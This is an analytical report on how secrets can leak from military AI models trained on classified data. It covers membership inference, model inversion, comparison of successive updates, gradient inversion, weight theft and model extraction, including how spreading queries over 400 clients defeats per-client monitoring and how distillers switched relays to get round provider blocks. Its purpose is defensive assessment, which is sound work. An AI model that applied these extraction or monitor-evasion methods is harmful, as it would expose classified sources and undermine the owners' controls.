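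The Enron experiment also showed that an attacker can often tell real numbers from invented ones by the probability the model assigns to its answer, which separated the two with an AUC of about 0.91.

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass over a million short passages. They then gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised only if the model produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded text that the base model could already reproduce. One 1.4-billion-weight model memorised 0.015 per cent of passages from general web text (about 150 per million) and 4.6 per cent of those from Enron emails (about 46,000 per million). The researchers attributed much of the memorisation in emails and chat logs to duplicated and templated text.

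Larger models memorised more. Across models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the memorisation rate was proportional to the number of weights raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data. A model ten times larger would memorise roughly 2.5 to 7 times as much. Hayes and colleagues found that memorisation rose steadily with size when they kept the data fixed, but not when they gave larger models more data. An agency with a given archive has a fixed amount of data, so experiments on one-billion-weight models probably understate how much a large commercial model would leak if fine-tuned on the same reports.

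The evidence is mixed on whether adapters are safer than full fine-tuning. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) presents low-rank adaptation as a potential way to preserve privacy. *SOFT* (2025) reports that leakage from full fine-tuning grows with model size and the number of training passes, and is already significant after one pass. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites an attack on adapters that reached an AUC of about 0.77 by using the base model for comparison. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91 for attacks on two small fine-tuned models, which also relied on comparing models.

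An attacker can use the base model to measure how confident the model was before it was trained on the secret reports. If an agency starts from an open model, anyone can download that baseline. An attacker can make a similar comparison between successive releases of the same model.

### Inversion of military image recognisers

Membership inference is of limited use against image recognisers such as those on mine-hunting drones, since an enemy will rarely have candidate photographs to test. It is also fairly easy to weaken. Jebreel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the LiRA attack's true-positive rate fell from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent. It fell to 0.5 per cent when they also started from a model already trained on other images,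 and the classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 94 to 97 per cent.

Model inversion tries to reconstruct training data from the model alone, without candidate records to test. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), sponsored by the US Military Academy, presents a tool that tests how vulnerable military image recognisers are to inversion. For each class, the tool adjusts an image to maximise the trained recogniser's response to that class. A generative network supplies the starting image and keeps the results closer to natural pictures. A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, then captions each reconstruction. The tool averages four equally weighted scores and rates an average below 55 per cent as low risk and one above 65 per cent as high.

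The researchers first tested three common recogniser designs on STL-10, a benchmark with ten classes of everyday objects, running each configuration 30 times. VGG16 was rated high risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low, although ResNet50 scored 55.9 per cent in a later comparison of captioning models, just above the low-risk cutoff. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 had no significant effect. The researchers also tried an attack that targets specific training images. Its most thorough version took 48 hours on two graphics processors and averaged 60.7 per cent for VGG16. This was lower than the main method's average, but the reconstructions were better for copying the model.

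The military test used a VGG16 recogniser trained on pictures of five types of vehicle: tanks, self-propelled artillery, air-defence vehicles, and the Soviet-designed BMP and BTR families of troop carriers. The attack produced 50 reconstructions per type. A second run improved the attacker's generative network and vision-language models by training them on the vehicle pictures.

| Score | How the tool calculates it | First run | Second run |
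|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Share of reconstructions that an independently trained recogniser puts in the right class | 100% | 97% |
| Feature loss | Share of captions from which a text classifier picks the right class | 14.6% | 27.7% |
| Label loss | How often a vision-language model gives the reconstructions the right label | 25.8% | 33.2% |
| Model-stealing loss | Accuracy, on the target's training data, of a substitute recogniser trained further on the reconstructions | 23.3% | 26.3% |
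| Average | Equal weights | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Both runs count as low risk, and even these averages overstate the attack's success. The quality score is nearly perfect because the attack keeps only images that the target recogniser already classifies correctly, and Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not capture what the images show. Without the quality score, the averages are about 21 and 29 per cent, while random guessing among five classes would give about 20. The second run also gave the attacker the target's own training data as prior knowledge, as a deliberate worst case, but an enemy who had those pictures would have little reason to reconstruct them.

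The low scores are not very reassuring, though. The recogniser was right on only 70 per cent of test images, and the researchers think this is partly why it leaked less than the STL-10 models. A recogniser good enough for combat might leak more. The scores also concern only classes, so they do not show whether an attacker could recover an individual surveillance photograph. Leaked classes still matter militarily, because an enemy could learn from the list of classes alone that the army has learned to recognise a new launcher.

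### Which case classified training resembles

Fine-tuning a language model on intelligence reports is more like the fine-tuning experiments than like training once through a large set of web text. An archive of 50,000 reports is smaller than the dataset that Noor and colleagues used, and far smaller than the seven million web texts used to train the 140-million-weight model in the study by Hayes and colleagues. Engineers often train a model on such a small collection several times over. The same code name or bridge may also appear in dozens of reports, and summaries quote the reports they cover. Deleting duplicate files wouldn't remove this repetition.

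Periodic retraining can increase the number of times a model trains on the same document. Suppose each monthly release starts from the previous one and makes three passes over the whole archive. By December, the model has trained on a January report 36 times. If each release instead starts from the clean base model, the December version has trained on that report only three times.

Some features of classified data help the defender. An informant's real name may appear only once, and the extraction experiments assume an attacker who already knows the words just before the secret. Standard forms make those words easy to guess, but a prompt such as "Source:" doesn't single out one report among thousands. Much of what a model memorises from such reports may also be the form's standard wording.

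The Pentagon plans to train commercial models on classified data. How easily that data could be recovered from a model depends on the size of the dataset and how many times the model is trained on it. If a model is trained once on millions of surveillance reports, most individual reports would be hard to recover. A few thousand battlefield assessments used five times each would be much more exposed, especially the names and places that recur in them.

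### Are the weights a secret document?

US rules suggest that a model trained on Secret reports is Secret by default, but it is less obvious that it should be. An adapter trained a thousand times on one report would be little more than a copy of it. A recogniser trained on millions of Secret sonar images might learn to classify new images without storing any that could be recovered. Most military models would fall somewhere between these two cases.

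Testing whether the secret information is in the model file at all is too broad, because a model can memorise text that nobody could extract by sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B and passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10<sup>−27</sup> of generating a 50-token passage could be enough to show that the model had memorised it. A computer that had made a billion attempts every second since the beginning of the universe would probably not have produced such a passage yet. Someone who already had the text could still confirm that the model had been trained on it.

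US forces already apply a narrower test to encrypted files. They send encrypted Secret files over unclassified networks, even though the files still contain the secrets, because nobody without the key can recover them. This fits a system that classifies information by the harm its disclosure would do. By the same reasoning, weights should be Secret if a capable enemy could recover secret information from them.

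Nobody can show that an enemy couldn't extract training data from a model. Cooper and colleagues stress that a failed extraction test is no evidence that a passage isn't memorised, since another prompt or method might extract it. Unlike an encrypted file, stolen weights have no key that the owner can withhold, so a thief can run every known attack on them and keep them until better attacks appear. Keeping the default label is therefore the cautious choice, even for a model that has passed every extraction test.

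Labeling the model Secret makes every drone that carries it Secret equipment, and sharing the model with an ally then requires the same permission as sharing the reports it trained on. A strict reading of the label would also make all of the model's output Secret, even a weather summary, until someone reviewed it. The safe way to preserve need-to-know is to let people query the model only if they are entitled to see everything it trained on.

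An authority would need evidence of how often each secret appeared during training, as well as the results of extraction tests, before lowering a model's classification. The case for lowering it would be strongest for an image recogniser trained on a large and varied collection, provided that the list of things it can recognise is not secret. The case would be weakest for a language-model adapter trained several times on the same few thousand reports.

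## What a series of updates reveals

Each update to an adaptive system gives an enemy another version of the model to compare with the last. Successive versions share most of their training data, so the differences between them come largely from the new data.

Suppose a headquarters announces that its last 100 patrols covered an average of 12 km, then updates the average to 12.1 km after one more patrol. Neither average reveals the length of any single patrol, but together they show that the newest one covered 101 × 12.1 − 100 × 12 = 22.1 km. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, make the same argument for averages in general and expect a similar effect in trained models. Subtracting one model version's weights from another's doesn't produce a readable report, though, so attackers usually compare how the two versions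 respond to the same inputs.

How much an adversary learns from a series of updates depends on what they can see. Someone who captures a drone in March and another in April has two full sets of weights. Someone with a stolen login sees only the model's answers, with or without the probabilities the model assigns to them. An eavesdropper on an encrypted link sees only the timing and size of updates.

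### Finding a new phrase by comparing two versions

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, devised a method for language models that needs only the probabilities each version gives to possible next words. For each word in a phrase, the attacker subtracts the old version's probability from the new version's, given the words before it. The sum is the phrase's differential score:

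DS = Σ [ *M*′(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>…*t*<sub>i−1</sub>) − *M*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>…*t*<sub>i−1</sub>) ]

Here *M* is the old version, *M*′ the new one and *t*<sub>i</sub> the *i*-th word. Suppose the brigade's February model trained on reports about the source Heron that the January model never saw. With invented probabilities, the phrase "Heron at the pump house" might score as follows:

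| Word | January | February | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.0001 | 0.0201 | 0.02 |
| at | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| pump | 0.001 | 0.701 | 0.70 |
| house | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Total | | | 1.97 |

The highest possible score for five words is 5. In the February model alone, the phrase about Heron has a probability of about 0.4 per cent, and stock phrases such as "no change since last report" may well rank above it. Those stock phrases were just as likely in the January model, so their differential scores are close to zero and the phrase about Heron ranks above them.

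The attacker doesn't need to know the phrase in advance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> five-word phrases, too many to score, so the software builds phrases one word at a time. It scores every word in the vocabulary, keeps the best, extends each of those with every word in the vocabulary, and again keeps the best. This search can miss a phrase that opens with common words, because its first words score poorly. A variant divides each word's rise in probability by its old probability, which favours words that were very unlikely before the update. "Heron" adds only 0.02 to the plain score but 200 to the relative one.

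To test the method, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted invented phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in collections of 0.9 million to 103 million tokens. They trained one model without the phrase and another with it. In most combinations of phrase, model and number of copies, the search ranked the planted phrase first. In a collection of 20 million tokens from Reddit, a phrase of rare words scored 2.83 with five copies and 3.96 with 500. A phrase mixing common and rare words scored only 0.23 with five copies.

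They then added real messages from an internet discussion group about ice hockey, which made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Without any hint of the subject, the search produced phrases such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff". In a similar test with messages about Middle Eastern politics, the sentence "Turkey searched an American plane" appeared six times in the new data. Given only the word "Turkey", the search ranked the sentence second. A search of the updated model alone didn't place it in the top 10,000. Rarer sentences were harder to find. One six-word sentence that appeared twice came close to the top only after the attacker supplied its first five words.

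Some of the output was false. "Arab governments invaded Turkey" appeared in none of the messages, yet it scored slightly higher than "Little resistance was offered", which appeared 12 times. An intelligence officer using this method would learn what the new reports were about, but would need other evidence before believing any particular sentence.

The way engineers made the update also affected the leak. When they retrained from scratch, mixing in public text didn't help, and one planted phrase scored 3.04 whether they added none or as much as the original collection held. Continuing to train the old model instead raised the score to between 3.25 and 3.56. A further round of training on other public text, with no release in between, cut it from 3.27 to 0.26. Armed forces could reduce this leak by holding back some versions, but that would leave older models in the field. The benefit would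 probably be smaller if every round trained on the whole archive again, because the secret phrase would return each time.

### What an attacker can learn from answers alone

An image classifier's answers also shift after an update. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) tested an attacker who could query a classifier but never saw its weights. The attacker sends the same 100 images to the classifier before and after an update. A ten-class classifier returns ten probabilities for each image, so the change in answers is a list of 1,000 numbers. The attacker then trains a similar classifier, updates 10,000 copies of it with known images, and trains a second network to infer the images from the change in answers they caused.

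When the model was updated with a single image, the attack identified the image's class correctly 96 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68 per cent on handwritten digits. Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. With 100 images, the attack identified the most common class in 29 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, about three times the rate for guessing. It could also produce rough pictures of the new images, such as a blurred aeroplane on a blue background. For the digits, these reconstructions were only 5.5 per cent closer to the originals than an average picture of the same class.

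Salem and colleagues call this a simplified setting. The update contained only new images, and the attacker knew how many there were and had similar images to practise on. An enemy could meet the last condition fairly easily in mine warfare, since it can photograph its own mines. Reconstructing anything from an update trained on thousands of recordings would be much harder.

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether comparing model versions improves membership inference. The attacker measures the model's error on a candidate record before and after the update, then takes the difference or the ratio. For a simple clothing-image classifier trained on 1,000 images and updated with ten more, the best comparison was right about whether an image was in the update 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent, close to chance, for the best attack on the new version alone. With 320 images in the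 update, comparison was still right 70 per cent of the time.

A longer series of versions can also show when a record was added to the training data. After eight updates to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack correctly identified both whether an image was in the new data and which update contained it in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 6.25 per cent for random guessing. An enemy who fed a brigade a false tip could in principle use such a series to find the month in which the tip entered the training data, and so learn how long the brigade takes to act on informants' tips.

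The leak was worse when conditions had changed sharply. Jagielski and colleagues trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles, then updated it with 50 images in which birds increasingly replaced cats and cars replaced aeroplanes. When the update used only new images, the attack's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 per cent as the change became more drastic. With a milder change, from cats to dogs and cars to trucks, accuracy fell. Sharp changes probably leak more because a model has to fit unfamiliar examples more closely. Armed forces update models largely because the enemy has done something new, so their most urgent updates may leak the most.

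In the best case for the attacker, 98 per cent of the images flagged as part of the update were in it, but the attacker found only about a fifth of the update's images. Half of the candidate images in this test came from the update. If only one in a hundred had, an attack with the same error rates would have been right about roughly a third of the images it flagged.

Hiding the probabilities would block this kind of comparison. Jagielski and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that an attacker who learns only whether each version's answer is right gains no advantage from access to the old version. A console that displays "mine" or "rock" without a confidence figure is therefore safer than one that displays both. Hiding the figure doesn't help once an enemy has the drone and can read the probabilities from its memory.

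### Adapters and successive versions

When a model is fine-tuned with an adapter, an attacker can use the base model as the older version. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested how much this helps membership inference. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model consistently improved attacks on models fine-tuned on medical questions. For models fine-tuned on chat data, the comparison helped until the models had badly overfitted, after which attacks that didn't use the base model did better.

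A jump in a phrase's probability is weak evidence by itself that the phrase was in the training data, since a model that learns a subject gets better at predicting all text about it. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered one model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, by 15.0 per cent on passages from the training data and by 14.7 per cent on similar passages from outside it. An attacker therefore needs to compare the jump for a suspected phrase with the jumps for other phrases on the same subject.

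The leak can appear early in fine-tuning. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested an attack on a robot-control model at successive stages of training. The attack's AUC was 0.50 before fine-tuning, no better than guessing, then 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The robot completed 60 per cent of its tasks after 1,000 steps and around 70 per cent later, so stopping early would have limited the leak but left the robot less capable. This is only indirect evidence about continual learning, because the model trained on the same demonstrations throughout.

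Someone with both sets of weights can also compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, built from base models of 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers ran each model and its base on random web text, averaged the differences in activations over the first few tokens, and translated those differences into words. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes yielded words such as "Culinary". An AI agent with these clues was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

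Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace, whereas public text didn't hide planted phrases in the earlier experiment. The two experiments tested for different things, and extra text may hide a model's general subject better than it hides a particular sentence. The activation method would easily reveal the subject of an adapter trained only on reports about one missile.

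An attacker can also use the change in weights to choose substitute training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) calculated the gradient that each of many public texts would produce and chose a set whose combined gradient pointed from the old weights towards the new ones. A model trained on 1,000 passages chosen this way from Wikipedia sorted news stories with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for random passages and 88 per cent for the real training data. The method doesn't recover the secret records, but an enemy could use it to reproduce part of what the model learned from them.

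### Removing a record can expose it

Suppose the brigade discovers that its model can reveal where Heron meets patrols, and sends out a corrected version. Anyone who kept the old version can now look for what changed.

One quick correction is to edit a single fact in the weights without retraining. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that common editing methods leave a fingerprint of the subject. In the simplest of them, the change to a table of weights is

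Δ*W* = *r* *k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*)

where *k* is the list of numbers by which the model represents the subject, *r* is the change the editor wants in the output, and *C* is a table estimated from general text. Multiplying by *C* cancels *C*<sup>−1</sup> in the numerator and leaves a table in which every row is a multiple of *k*. The attacker runs a list of candidate names through the old model and picks the one whose numbers match. A second step tries possible questions about that name to find the one on which the new version has become far more certain. The attacker then puts that question to the old version, which still gives the original answer.

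The attack identified over 99 per cent of edited subjects in a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. It requires the weights from before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method, and candidate lists that include the right name and question. An attacker could easily compile a list of villages or known officers, but an informant's code name might not be on any list.

Retraining from scratch without the record leaves no such fingerprint, but comparing the old and new versions can still help the attacker. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a set of texts, then fine-tuned the base model again without a tenth of them. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to complete it word for word. At each step, the attack exaggerated the difference between the versions, favouring words that were likely under the old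 version but not the new one. On one benchmark, the attacker recovered 38.4 per cent of the deleted texts using only the old version of Llama 2 7B, and 43.8 per cent using both versions. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the rate rose from 10.1 to 22.4 per cent.

Deletion protected the texts from anyone who had only the new version, which completed at most about 1 per cent of them. The old version was the main source of the leak, and a brigade can't withdraw it from a drone that the enemy already holds. An attacker who never had the old weights could instead use probabilities saved from earlier queries.

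### Turning gradients back into data

In federated learning, seeing one device's gradient or weight change before the server combines it with others gives a much more direct view of the data than comparing finished models.

Suppose a model with two inputs predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*, and training reduces the square of its error *e*. The gradient for one record is (2*ex*<sub>1</sub>, 2*ex*<sub>2</sub>, 2*e*). If a device sends the gradient (6, 10, 2), dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the exact private record, *x*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 5.

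A large network rarely allows such a simple division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced it with a search, which requires the gradient and the weights that the device used to compute it:

1. Fill a dummy input and a dummy label with random numbers.
2. Run them through the model and calculate their gradient.
3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the stolen one.
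4. Adjust the dummy input and label to shorten the distance, then repeat from step 2.

As the two sets of gradients converge, the dummy input usually comes to resemble the private one. Zhu and colleagues recovered near-exact copies of photographs, including faces, and three sentences from a conference website with only a few wrong words. They used networks with random, untrained weights and modified the image network to suit the attack. Adding enough gradient noise to stop the attack cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76 to about 45 per cent.

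The search doesn't always converge on the right answer, but Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, found a way to read the label directly from the gradient for a common type of classifier. A spy on the server could learn that a drone had just trained on a picture of a mine, even without recovering the picture.

Larger batches make the attack harder because the device averages the gradients of all the records in a batch. In the two-input model, suppose a batch contains the record (3, 5) with an error of 1 and the record (7, 1) with an error of 3. The average gradient is (24, 8, 4), and division gives (6, 2), which matches neither record. Bigger networks provide more numbers to separate the records with, but the computation required grows quickly. *SPEAR++* (2025) improves on an attack whose running time rose exponentially with batch size, and handles batches ten times larger. It also describes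 the vulnerability of real systems as still disputed.

Taking several training steps before sending an update also usually helps protect the training data, because the server receives only the total change and an attacker there doesn't see the weights at the intermediate steps. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested this on adapters for image models, with 16 private images per device and two to eight steps before each transmission. The extra steps generally made the images harder to reconstruct, but one attack that used added clues about their layout improved as the number of steps rose.

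Many demonstrations of gradient inversion use conditions that favour the attacker. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, tested five attacks in the easiest case, where a device sends the gradient of a single image early in training. Other researchers have extended gradient inversion to large batches, leaks that build up over many rounds, and language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

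A drone that learns from one sonar contact and immediately transmits the gradient would be close to the easiest target, much easier than one that trains on a thousand recordings for several passes and sends only the total change. Capturing another drone in the fleet could give an enemy the necessary weights, but not the gradient, which travels encrypted. The main threat is therefore an intruder on the server, unless secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of many contributions. An enemy who recorded the encrypted gradient and later broke the encryption could also run the attack.

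### What encrypted updates still disclose

Encryption hides the content of an update but does little to hide its length or when it was sent. The low-rank adapter described earlier has 131,072 numbers for one table of weights, or about 262 kilobytes at two bytes each. The full table would take about 34 megabytes. An eavesdropper can tell from the length alone which of the two was sent, and would notice if engineers doubled the adapter's size.

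*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) uses packet sizes, directions and intervals to identify the type of model that devices are training. *FLARE* (2025) applies the idea to encrypted Wi-Fi, where different model designs produce different volumes and bursts of traffic. The dataset and the training software also affect the traffic, which makes the design harder to isolate. *FLINT* (2026) infers the design from the radio signalling of a 5G network, without access to individual packets. Knowing the design can help an attacker choose a method or build a similar model to practise on, but it doesn't reveal any training data.

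The timing of updates probably matters more in war. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey of networks of small connected devices, warns that the volume and rhythm of updates can show which devices are active, and that an observer can match these patterns to events. The risk is greater on low-bandwidth networks, where each transmission stands out. If a mine-hunting drone sends an update only after it finds something unfamiliar, an enemy who has just laid a new type of mine can learn from a burst of traffic that the drone has found it.

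Operators can pad every update to the same size and send updates at random times, as the survey suggests, or send one on a fixed schedule even when the device has learned nothing new. Either method uses extra capacity, which a poor radio link may not have. Padding also doesn't hide the transmission itself, which may reveal the position of a vehicle that is meant to stay silent.

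## How a model can be stolen

Most attempts to recover secrets from a model begin with obtaining the model or an imitation of it. An enemy can copy the weights from a computer network or capture a device that carries them. An enemy who can only query the model can build an imitation from its answers to many queries, which is called model extraction.

| | Copying from a network | Capturing a device | Model extraction |
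|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into a server that holds the weights, and a way to get the file out | The device, and a way past any encryption on it | A login, or another way to send inputs and see answers |
| What the thief gets | The exact weights, or an adapter that needs its base model | The exact weights, with the software and sensors that use them | An imitation with different weights |
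| Capability | All of it | All of it | As much as the imitation learns |
| Blind spots | Unlimited private testing | The same, with real sensors | Approximate, since a trick that fools the imitation may not fool the original |
| Training data | Unlimited private attempts to recover it | The same | Only what the answers reveal |
| Can the owner tell? | Perhaps never | The device is missing, but it may simply have sunk | Perhaps, from unusual queries |

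### Copying the weights from a network

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, most of which attackers have already used against other kinds of system. They include exploiting outdated software, stealing passwords, bribing staff and finding an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Extra copies are a particular problem for adaptive systems, because every release can leave behind an older version, several rejected candidates and their backups.

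Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

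A commercial rival that steals a model mainly gains its capability. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only to run the model, and no company monitors how the copy is used. An enemy navy may care more about what the model fails to recognise. It could show a stolen mine recogniser thousands of pictures of its own mines, with different coatings and shapes, and then lay the ones that the recogniser misses.

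### File size and outflow limits

The size of a large model gives it some natural protection, because copying it takes time. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. A connection of 1 Gbit/s carries 125 MB per second, so copying the file takes about 19 minutes. If a hardware device on the only outgoing line lets through no more than 1 GB a day, the same theft takes 140 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid attention needs almost four years.

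Ordinary use can continue under such a limit because answers are small. A limit of 1 GB a day allows about 330,000 pages of text, at about 3 KB per page. The experts RAND interviewed still argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

The limit protects much less when the stolen file is small:

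| File | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 140 days |
| The same model, compressed to half a byte per weight | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 35 days |
| Adapter | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 5 hours |
| Image recogniser with 25 million weights | 50 MB | 0.4 seconds | 1.2 hours |

The compressed model would lose some accuracy, but probably not enough to matter to a thief. The adapter is the more serious problem because it can be stolen in five hours and may hold most of what the system learned from classified data. For the adapter to take as long to steal as the full model, the limit would have to fall to about 1.4 MB a day, or fewer than 500 pages of text for the whole site.

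An adapter works only with its base model, because it consists of corrections to that model's weights and produces nonsense when applied to different ones. If an agency fine-tuned an open model, the thief can download the same one. If the base is a closed commercial model, the thief has to steal that too, perhaps from the company that made it. That company's security matters to the agency even if the company's staff never see a classified report.

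*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, relies on a hardware limit of this kind as the last barrier. It explicitly assumes that the protected model is much larger than the outputs people need, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption often won't hold for adaptive military AI, because the outputs people need include new adapters. Under the draft, anything over the limit leaves on encrypted physical media. An armed force could apply that rule to every adapter, whatever its size, so that no weights leave over the network, but a device on the line would still have to distinguish disguised weights from ordinary answers.

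### Capturing a device

RAND wrote mainly for companies that keep their models in guarded buildings, and its list of physical ways to steal a model includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. A drone that hunts mines in enemy waters can be lost without a break-in or a takeover. It has to carry the complete model, including the base and any adapter, to work out of contact with shore, so the model is no longer protected by keeping the two apart.

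Encryption helps if the drone is switched off when the enemy finds it. But a drone that must restart at sea without a person to enter a password has to carry the key or some means of obtaining it, and the enemy can take the hardware apart to look for the key. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, so these chips are not designed to withstand this.

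Besides the weights, the captor gets the threshold above which the drone reports a mine and the software that cleans up the sonar signal. These make blind spots easier to find than the weights alone would. The captor can lower a real mine into the water, run the drone past it and see whether the drone reports anything, then change the mine's coating and repeat the test.

The owner will at least know that a drone is missing, and retraining the others may remove the weaknesses the enemy found. Retraining won't protect any secrets in the captured weights. A cloud-only contract like OpenAI's avoids the risk altogether, but a drone that depends on a cloud model loses access to the model when the enemy jams the link.

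### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, a thief sends inputs to the model, records its outputs, and trains a substitute on the pairs, without accessing the weights. If a recogniser returns only one of ten labels, each output carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 2,500 outputs carry at most about one kilobyte, far too little to specify millions of weights. The rest of the substitute's performance has to come from the thief's own data and design choices, and the substitute may differ from the original on inputs the thief didn't send.

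Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that an attacker can use a substitute model to develop ways of evading the original without querying it again. Their study, from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tests whether defenders of military networks would notice a model being stolen.

The defence they tested, called PRADA, measures the distances between one client's successive queries and raises an alarm if these depart from the bell curve expected of ordinary use. It needs enough queries for reliable statistics, so in this test it did not assess a client until that client had sent 50. The target was a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.4 per cent accuracy, and the attacker had 2,500 queries. The researchers ran four versions of the attack. The table shows the precision of PRADA's alarms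 and its recall, which is the share of attack queries that it flagged.

| Attack and defence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One client, monitored individually | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients taking turns, monitored individually | No correct alarms | 0% |
| 400 clients taking turns, monitored as one stream | 100% | 83.1% |
| The same, with 99% harmless queries mixed in | 1.0% | 99.3% |

Spreading the attack over 400 clients completely defeated the monitoring of individual clients, because each sent only six or seven queries and the monitoring needed at least 50. Pooling the clients' queries made the attack detectable again. When the attacker then hid it among harmless queries, the defence flagged almost everything. Its precision was 1 per cent, no better than flagging every query, since only about one query in a hundred belonged to the attack.

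The mixed attack's volume made it much more conspicuous. Hiding 2,500 queries in traffic that is 99 per cent harmless takes about 250,000 queries, or 625 per client. The attacker's own clients also sent the harmless queries, so investigating the accounts behind the false alarms might still have identified the attacker. That would be harder on a live network, where honest users' queries would be mixed in with the attacker's.

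How serious this is for an armed force depends on how an enemy would get 400 identities. Stealing 400 analysts' logins on a classified network would be a large operation, and an attacker who managed it would probably have more valuable uses for them than copying a recogniser. Schwarzer and colleagues have in mind networks that connect many sensors, vehicles and allied systems, where captured or compromised machines could supply the identities. They report results on detection but not the accuracy of the stolen copy. Digit recognition is also far easier to imitate than sonar interpretation, which would probably take an attacker many more queries.

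If a language model was trained on secret reports, its answers may be more useful to an intruder than a copy of the model. An intruder who collects thousands of answers about an enemy's air defences already has intelligence, even if no one trains a substitute on them.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

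On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling other companies' AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's account of the advisory, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies together obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, in campaigns dating back to at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build their models. They also say that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent obtaining data this way.

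The methods resemble the attack Schwarzer and colleagues simulated. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists fraudulent accounts, resellers that remove customer information, and a grey market of relays known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can expose reasoning the provider meant to hide.

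Chinese officials reject the accusations. When the White House made a similar charge in an April memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes the issue as a pretext for a new round of technology controls, which it attributes to American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

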